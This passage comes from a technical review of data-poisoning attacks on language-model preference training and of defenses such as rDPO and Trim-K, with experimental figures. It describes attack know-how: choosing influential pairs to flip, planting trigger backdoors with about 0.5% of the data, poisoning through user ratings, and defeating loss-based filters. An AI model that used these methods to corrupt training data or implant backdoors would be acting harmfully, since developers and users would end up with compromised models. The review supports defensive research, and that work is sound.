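If ‖g†‖ exceeds this value, no choice of K flips reaches the target exactly. A second certificate instead uses √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of shifts. The spectral norm measures how strongly the shifts can reinforce one another.

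Yang and colleagues measured coherence on two subsets of Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons. Coherence was 0.81 in a random subset of 401 pairs and 0.26 in a subset chosen for its low overlap. Ten flips could therefore shift the gradient by up to 9.1 times B in the random subset and 5.8 times B in the low-overlap subset. Overlap strengthens an attack but also makes the right flips harder to find, and the greedy method made more mistakes on the random subset.

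The coherence certificate is probably too weak for most real datasets, because two near-duplicate pairs are enough to raise μ almost to 1. Both certificates also cover only one chosen target, so the same number of flips could still do other damage.

The experiments on this dataset tested how well the search finds flips more than how much harm the flips can do. Yang and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn the text into features, and trained only a log-linear policy on top. They built each target from flips they had planted, so they knew that a solution existed. Flipping seven of the 50 pairs changed the trained policy measurably. However, the results don't indicate how many flips an attack on a chatbot would need, because this policy only scores existing answers.

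### Cheaper labels for the same reward model

Many different sets of labels can produce the same trained model. Kusaka and colleagues study a reward model that is linear in n features. The labels affect its training only through n sums, one per feature, so any two sets of labels with the same sums give the same reward model. HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons and Llama-2-7B has only 4,096 features, so an attacker has a lot of room to look for a set that gives the same model with fewer flipped labels.

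To bound the cost from below, write pᵢ for the part of the planned change to label i that the features can register. The attacker must then change at least

Σ pᵢ² / max |pᵢ|

labels, counting fractional changes. In simulations, this bound was within a factor of about three to four of a practical upper estimate. Savings appeared once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features.

The analysis also implies that, as long as the features stay fixed, adding more of them may increase the number of labels an attacker must flip and won't reduce it, because each additional feature is another sum the attacker has to match. This protection can disappear when training changes the whole network. In the worst case, the features adapt so that only one sum matters, although Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic to describe practice.

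### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker who can't change existing labels may still be able to add new comparisons, an attack called injection. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack.

Injecting a mislabeled pair has less effect than flipping an existing label on the same question, because the correct label stays in place. In a group of identical, correctly labeled pairs, reaching an even split takes twice as many injections as flips. Reaching a margin of 2 for the wrong answer takes about eight times as many injections as flips, because each injected pair loses weight as the policy shifts toward the wrong answer. However, injection lets the attacker target a topic or trigger that no existing pair mentions, so no correct labels directly oppose the new ones.

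Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of added pairs. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. But the proportional growth appears in the upper bounds, which give a number that is *enough*. For DPO with N existing pairs, the lower bound is roughly

3.6λD² − N,

where D is the distance between the target and reference parameters, minus a tolerance. This bound falls as the dataset grows and soon becomes negative, so it doesn't prove that large datasets are safe.

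### The first attacks on language models

The first attacks on language models date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a universal backdoor, a trigger that made a model answer harmful requests on any topic. Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues introduced RLHFPoison, which flips labels to make answers longer while changing little else. In *Best-of-Venom*, Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues injected new pairs.

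The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a project in which small amounts of poisoned data made models less helpful, harmless and truthful. The survey also reports Rando and Tramèr's finding that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning and often generalize the poisoned behavior more strongly.

Kusaka and colleagues reran RLHFPoison with DPO, flipping 5% of the labels and training for three epochs with β = 0.1. They then used their own method to look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. Length increases are relative to the same model trained on the original labels.

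| Data | Model | Longer answers with 5% flips | Reduced flip rate | Longer answers after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | +55% | 3.5% | +27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | +108% | 3.5% | +87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | +163% | 4.0% | +127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | +44% | 4.3% | +40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | +29% | 4.5% | +29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | +25% | 4.6% | +37% |

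Flipping one label in twenty more than doubled the average answer length of both Llama models on HH-RLHF. Random flips at that rate should barely affect length. Suppose longer and shorter answers each win half the time before the attack. If every flip favors the longer answer, it then wins 55% of the time, a margin of 0.20. At β = 0.1, a policy that learned only this pattern would raise the odds of the longer answer in each pair by a factor of about seven.

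The reduction in flips is less impressive than the theory suggests. On HH-RLHF, the attack on Phi-3.5-mini lost half of its effect when the number of flips fell by 30%, so the remaining flips were less effective on average than the original ones. The attack on Llama-2-7B lost only a fifth of its effect with a similar reduction, but the standard error of the original effect is about a third of the effect itself. The table also lacks the natural control, an RLHFPoison attack that simply flips fewer labels.

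### Backdoors from half a percent of the data

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared randomly chosen pairs with pairs chosen for their influence on DPO. It used 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. The backdoor attacks added a trigger to the prompt as well as flipping the label, so an attacker who controls only labels could not carry them out.

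The attacker first trains a clean model and then picks the pairs with the largest positive margins. The paper calls this margin the "DPO score", but its gradient formula uses the same name for the DPO weight, which is smallest for those pairs. Here the term clearly refers to the margin, because the paper describes picking pairs that maximize the clean model's error.

A separate reward model then scored how much more harmful the answers were with the trigger than without it. These are the scores after five epochs, where zero means that the trigger had no effect:

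| Pairs altered | Llama-2: random | Llama-2: chosen | Mistral: random | Mistral: chosen | Gemma: random | Gemma: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4% | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, can poison DPO. For Llama-2, poisoning a carefully selected 0.5% of pairs had nearly the same effect as poisoning a random 4%, and GPT-4 rated both models 3.4 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral and Gemma needed about 1%. Careful selection therefore reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of roughly four to eight.

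The 0.5% figure also depends on long training. When the attacker selected that share of pairs, Llama-2's harmfulness rating was 2.1 after two epochs, compared with 2.0 for randomly selected pairs, and reached 3.4 only after five. Developers who train for one or two epochs would be less exposed to this attack.

An attacker also needs a good copy of the model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama-2's barely overlapped with either. Choosing pairs by the direction of their gradients or to cover a variety of topics worked no better than choosing them by margin alone.

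### General damage takes far more flips

Attacks on harmlessness were much less efficient without a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts, flipping 25% of the data, chosen by margin, had about the same effect on Mistral as flipping 50% at random. Labels carry no information when 50% are flipped at random, so choosing by margin halved the number of flips needed to keep the model from learning harmlessness from the data.

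This gap between backdoors and general damage fits the theory. An attacker without a trigger has to outweigh the thousands of correct pairs that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A trigger appears only in the attacker's pairs, so the correct pairs oppose it only indirectly. The policy first has to learn that the trigger changes which answer is preferred, but a distinctive phrase makes that easy.

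An adversary can cause a narrower kind of general damage with few flips, as the length attack shows. If the correct labels don't correlate strongly with a feature such as length, a few percent of flips that all favor the same direction can determine which direction the model learns to prefer.

### Poisoning through user ratings

Companies also train models on the ratings users give to chatbot answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what one malicious user could do with ordinary access. The user can't write the training answers, but can steer the chatbot into sometimes producing a false statement and then rate that answer highly.

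The first experiment placed poisoned examples directly in the training data to test how much false information preference training could implant in principle. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% promoted false claims about invented creatures or objects, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. After training, Zephyr-7B chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only such benchmarks would have missed the attack.

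Hillel and colleagues report that prompts and ratings alone can also implant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. Most of their experiments used KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers instead of pairs, but the effect persisted with DPO.

One user could supply far less than 10% of a popular chatbot's ratings. Hillel and colleagues address this by citing evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. This is plausible for an invented creature, since almost nobody else will rate answers about it. For a well-known fact, other users' ratings and what the model learned before preference training would counteract the attacker's ratings.

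### What the extra weight contributes

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the best pairs to flip are those that the clean model ranks most confidently. DPO gives these pairs more weight once they are flipped, but this explains only part of the adversary's gain, because the weighting can at most double a flipped label's effect on the gradient.

Labels that were already wrong could account for another factor of about two. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, a quarter of random flips are corrections, which leaves a random attack with half its intended effect. Pairs with large margins are mostly labeled correctly, so nearly every flip among them does harm. Together, the two factors explain at most a fourfold gain, but the measured gain was between fourfold and eightfold. The rest probably comes from the content of the pairs, since those with the largest margins likely show the clearest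 contrast between a safe answer and a harmful one.

The extra weight also hinders the attacker, because the remaining correct labels gain influence once the policy ranks a question wrongly. In the example with 1,000 copies of one comparison, flipping 501 labels leaves DPO's margin close to zero, at −0.004. With the "unhinged" loss, which weights every pair equally, the same 501 flips would lower the margin without limit.

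Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lowering β made their backdoors more effective, because a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference. A smaller β has sometimes looked like a defense because each flip then shifts the gradient less. The lower bound of ‖g†‖/(2β) flips is consistent with their finding, because a smaller β also reduces the effect of the correct labels.

### Is a separate reward model safer?

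In theory, training a reward model first, rather than using DPO, makes little difference to what an adversary can achieve. Reward models use the same logistic loss as DPO, and Yang and colleagues show that a flip also shifts a linear reward model's gradient by a fixed amount. Kusaka and colleagues note that the two methods have the same optimal policy. A set of flips that works against one should therefore work against the other, provided both can represent the same rewards and training reaches the optimum.

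Nika and colleagues are more favorable to DPO, concluding that it becomes less susceptible than the two-stage pipeline as the target moves further from the reference. Their theorem relies on the lower bound described above, so it is informative only when 3.6λD² exceeds the number of existing pairs. With λ = 1 and 100,000 pairs, D would have to exceed 167. The resistance also comes from the explicit penalty λ, which the standard DPO loss doesn't include.

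The two-stage pipeline may resist carefully chosen flips better than DPO does. With random backdoor pairs, attacks on both methods needed about 4–5% of the data, and a direct comparison at 10% found similar damage. Choosing influential pairs made attacks on DPO much more effective. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr saw no gain when they tried something similar against the two-stage pipeline, choosing pairs with the largest difference in reward. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of learning provide some protection.

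That comparison is weak evidence, because the two attacks come from different studies and the failure of one selection rule doesn't rule out a better one. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model itself is easy to poison, so any protection must come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers can test a reward model before using it to train the policy, which would help them notice broad damage such as a new preference for long answers. They would miss a backdoor unless the test prompts contained the trigger.

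## Do remedies for random error also stop chosen flips?

An adversary can choose flips that break the assumptions behind each remedy. Corrections for a known flip rate assume that flips are unrelated to content. Redescending losses assume the policy already favors the better answer, and most cleaning methods assume errors look unusual beside the other labels. One attack on a single topic can violate all three assumptions.

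### Flips concentrated on one topic

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and 100 of them are about how long to boil an egg. Careful labelers would always choose the eleven-minute answer A over the three-minute answer B. An attacker flips 80 of these 100 labels and leaves the rest alone. Only 0.8% of all labels are wrong, but B now wins 80% of the egg comparisons. If no other pairs affect the policy's answers about eggs, DPO settles at a margin of −1.39 for the true ranking. The last column below uses RE-PO's formula with a flip rate of 10%.

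| Egg labels | Number | Recorded margin | DPO loss | Estimated chance that the label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 69% |
| Flipped | 80 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 97% |

The correct labels have seven times the loss of the flipped ones. A filter that drops high-loss pairs would therefore remove the correct labels first, and a method that reverses suspicious labels would change them to match the attacker's. Estimating each annotator's reliability doesn't help either. If one account supplied all 80 flips, its egg labels would agree with the policy, so it would look more reliable than the annotators who answered correctly.

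Giving rDPO the exact overall flip rate of 0.8% makes little difference, moving the margin on the egg pairs from −1.39 to −1.42. With an assumed rate of 10%, the margin falls to −1.95, and from 20% upward it has no lower limit.

The sigmoid loss has no balance margin, so it strengthens the wrong preference without limit. A loss that more strongly discounts comparisons that contradict the policy can resist the attack, but only if the policy already favors the right answer by enough. Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.5 keeps the right ranking if other cooking questions have already given the policy a margin above 1.39, but it learns the wrong answer if the margin starts at zero.

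Checks that use outside information can still catch the attacker's flips. A reward model trained on other data would probably rank A above B, as would a person who relabeled the egg questions. But a random audit of 400 comparisons would include only about three of the flips, too few to stand out from ordinary mistakes.

### Guarantees against an adversary

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove what rDPO can still guarantee in this situation. Their adversary inspects the data and changes up to a share α of the labels, on top of random flips at a known rate ε. For a log-linear policy with d parameters and n pairs, the bound on lost reward is proportional to

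√α / (γ(1 − 2ε)) + √(d/n) / (γ(1 − 2ε)),

apart from a small regularization term. As in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed margins. The second term covers random flips and shrinks as the dataset grows. It also improves on Chowdhury and colleagues' result for lost reward, which shrinks only with the fourth root of n. The first term doesn't depend on n, so collecting more data with the same share of corrupted labels doesn't reduce it.

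This formula applies when the adversary acts after the random flips. rDPO multiplies the effect of every flip by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 at ε = 30%, and in this order nothing offsets that increase for the adversary's flips. If the adversary acts first, the later random flips reduce the effect of its flips by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so the first term loses its factor of 1/(1 − 2ε).

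The bound uses an error averaged over the whole dataset, so it can hold even when the egg attack succeeds. If the attack moves the margin on the egg pairs from 2 to −1.39 and changes nothing else, the root-mean-square error over all 10,000 pairs is only 0.34. A policy with an average error that small can still give the wrong answer to every question about eggs.

Zhou and colleagues also compare DPO with the two-stage pipeline. The pipeline can choose its policy pessimistically, by evaluating each policy under the least favorable reward model that fits the data. The data then need to cover only the policy that the chosen one is compared with, whereas the bound for DPO needs data that cover every policy in the class. This favors the pipeline in theory, though ordinary RLHF doesn't include the pessimistic step.

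Their experiment is less informative about adversaries because the corrupted labels were a random subset. They trained GPT-2 Large with rDPO on synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial advice, and corrupted 10% of the labels before or after adding random flips. rDPO beat the starting model 69.6% of the time when the corruption came first and 65.4% when it came last. With more random flips, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%. Corrupting last gave worse results, as predicted, but it also left more labels flipped (about 34% compared with 32% at the lower rate of random flips, and 44% compared with 40% at the higher rate), which could explain much of the gap.

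*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter with a guarantee for the two-stage pipeline. The adversary can alter both the labels and the features of a limited share of pairs. The method, trimmed maximum likelihood, fits a linear reward model, keeps the pairs that the model fits best, and refits until the likelihood stops improving. It drops as many pairs as are assumed to be corrupted.

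On the egg data, this filter could drop all 20 correct labels. The strongest guarantee excludes such cases by requiring the data to cover every feature direction well. Its coverage measure must be at least five times the corrupted share, which makes the threshold 0.04 in this example. If only the egg pairs use some feature, and their feature differences have length 1, the coverage in that direction is 0.01. Under weaker coverage conditions, Mandal and colleagues prove bounds that grow with the square root or fourth root of the corrupted share. Their experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world, and they leave language models to future work.

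### Trim-K removes the pairs that could do most harm

In 2025, Nika and colleagues listed label-flip attacks and attacks on robust learners among the open questions. Yang and colleagues addressed both in October 2026 with Trim-K, which they believe is the first version of DPO designed to withstand chosen flips. Trim-K scores each pair by how much harm flipping it could do, without trying to find the flipped labels. For a log-linear policy, flipping a pair shifts its gradient by βΔψ, and the score is the length of that vector, s = β‖Δψ‖. Reversing the label changes only the sign of Δψ, so an attacker who controls only labels can't change a pair's score.

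The developer supplies an upper limit K on the number of flips. Trim-K then removes the K pairs with the highest scores s from the N pairs and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO.

In this example, ten correctly labeled pairs all support the same preference, with β = 1. One pair has a score of 2, another has 1.8, and the other eight have 0.5 each. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. The table gives the average push toward the better answer when an attacker can flip two labels.

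| Method | No flips | Two strongest pairs flipped | Two weak pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Trim-K, K = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Flipping the two strongest pairs nearly stops DPO from learning, and trimming prevents this. But trimming also weakens learning when there is no attack, and it makes flips among the weak pairs more harmful.

The error bound adds these two costs. For any choice of at most K flips, the gradient that Trim-K follows differs from the gradient of DPO on the full, clean dataset by at most

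B + Kδ / (N − K).

B is the bias from losing clean data, and δ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. In the toy case, B is 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14 at the start of training, and the surviving attack can add 2 × 0.5/8 = 0.125. The total, 0.265, equals the gap between 0.39 and Trim-K's worst result, 0.125. Without trimming, two flips can shift the gradient by 0.38.

A developer can't measure B without clean labels, so Yang and colleagues also bound it using only the scores. B is at most the sum of the K highest scores plus Kδ, all divided by N. This bound can't establish that trimming helps, because its first part, the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, is already the most that K flips can do to undefended DPO. In the toy case, it gives a total of 0.605 for Trim-K, compared with 0.38 for no defense. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

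The guarantee for the final policy is even looser, because it divides the gradient error by the curvature of the loss. The main tests use 384 features and β = 1. If the features vary in every direction, the curvature is then at most 1/384, so the bound on the parameter error is at least 384 times the bound on the gradient error. A quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference adds curvature, but it also biases the policy when the data are clean.

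Soft-Trim-K reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring pairs instead of removing them. At the setting used in the main tests, the weight rises from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 at the cutoff and averages 0.38.

### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. A frozen language model represented each answer with 384 features, and training adjusted only a log-linear policy on top. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 labels in one of three ways. They chose pairs at random, chose the pairs with the highest scores, or used their earlier targeted attack to steer training toward a policy on the opposite side of the reference policy from the clean policy.

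They then compared each defended policy's probability distribution over 100 candidate answers per prompt with that of the clean-trained policy. The figures below are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are zero when the two distributions match. The regularized versions add the quadratic penalty at the same strength. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K were given the correct K, and rDPO was given the correct flip rate.

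| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularized Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
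| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO is the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, where it ends almost four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. Dr. DPO does nearly as badly. Measured in parameters, both finish 54 to 58 units from the clean policy, although the attacker's own target was only about 40 units away. Yang and colleagues explain Dr. DPO's failure much as the egg example suggests: it discounts the correct labels that oppose the attack.

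Trim-K's best result comes against an attack that ranks pairs the same way the defense does, so trimming removes exactly the flipped pairs. The policy's distance from the reference result falls from 0.155 to 0.018. The remaining distance comes from the lost data, since trimming 30% of a clean dataset leaves the policy equally far from the reference result. None of the tests includes an attacker who knows about the defense and flips only pairs below the cutoff.

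Trimming alone made the result worse against the targeted attack. It removed only 42% of the flips, which lowered the flip rate from 30% to about 25%, and it also removed nearly 28,000 correctly labeled pairs with large feature differences.

Most of the improvement there came from regularization, which reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, to 0.1176. Removing the same number of pairs at random instead gave about 0.127, so the ranking accounts for roughly three quarters of the small gain from trimming. With random flips or clean data, removing pairs by rank did slightly more harm than removing them at random, because it discards the pairs from which the policy learns most.

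Even without an attack, the penalty moves the policy 0.069 away from the clean result, farther than plain DPO moves when 30% of the labels are flipped at random.

WDPO and KLDPO, which were designed to handle changes in the user population, were the best defenses against the targeted attack. WDPO's penalty grows with the distance from the reference, so it may work mainly as regularization. KLDPO gives extra weight to high-loss pairs, which can include correctly labeled pairs after a concentrated attack. But both methods stay about 0.1 from the clean policy in every column, so they may appear robust because they learn less from any labels.

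The features were also too crude to distinguish the two answers in 35,256 of the training pairs, so flipping those labels had no effect. This is probably because the researchers joined each answer to its prompt and cut the text off after 256 tokens, so a long prompt left no room for the answer. The chosen attacks could avoid these pairs, so they flipped about 38% of the remaining labels.

### Smaller attacks and a guessed budget

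Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, flipping 5% to 30% of them. A rate of 30% is far above what most attackers could manage, and they call it a stress test. These distances cover only the two answers in each held-out pair, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Flips | DPO | Trim-K | Regularized DPO | Regularized Trim-K |
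|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 5% flips, the regularized defenses did more harm than good, ending two to nearly three times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. At 10%, they roughly tied with plain DPO on Stanford Human Preferences and still did worse on the other two datasets. They clearly beat it only at 20% and above. Trimming without regularization did not beat plain DPO at any flip rate on any dataset.

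Pathmanathan and colleagues planted backdoors by altering between 0.5% and 5% of the data, the range where these defenses have the greatest drawbacks relative to the damage they prevent. Those attacks also changed the prompts, which the guarantee for Trim-K doesn't cover. A policy could also contain a backdoor even if its average distance from the clean policy is low.

The developer must also guess K. The guarantee fails if K is below the true number of flips, and a K that is too high discards more clean data. In a test with 20% flips, Yang and colleagues varied the assumed share from 0% to 32%, and the distance for regularized Trim-K barely changed. It fell from 0.0390 with no trimming to 0.0357 at 32% on Stanford Human Preferences, and from 0.0636 to 0.0628 on HH-RLHF. A wrong guess has little effect mainly because trimming adds so little to the penalty.

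They also tried choosing K by measuring the distance to the clean policy on held-out pairs, which a real developer couldn't do. For Trim-K without regularization, this gave K = 0, meaning no trimming, in eight of nine runs.

### Policies that aren't log-linear

Trim-K depends on scores that stay fixed during training. In a neural policy these scores change, so a pair that looks harmless at the start can become influential later. The proofs also rely on convexity, so they don't apply to neural policies.

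Yang and colleagues tested this case with a network of only 272 trainable parameters on top of frozen features. With 30% targeted flips, the distance from the clean policy was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for regularized Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced the distance for regularized Trim-K to 0.106. Trimming without regularization again did worse than DPO, at 0.297.

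None of these policies generates text, so the experiments don't measure whether the defense keeps a chatbot's answers safe or accurate. Applying Trim-K to a full language model would require computing the norm of a gradient difference for every pair. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, that norm probably depends on the length of the answers as well as their content. Trim-K might then remove many of the pairs with the longest answers, whether or not an attacker had flipped them.
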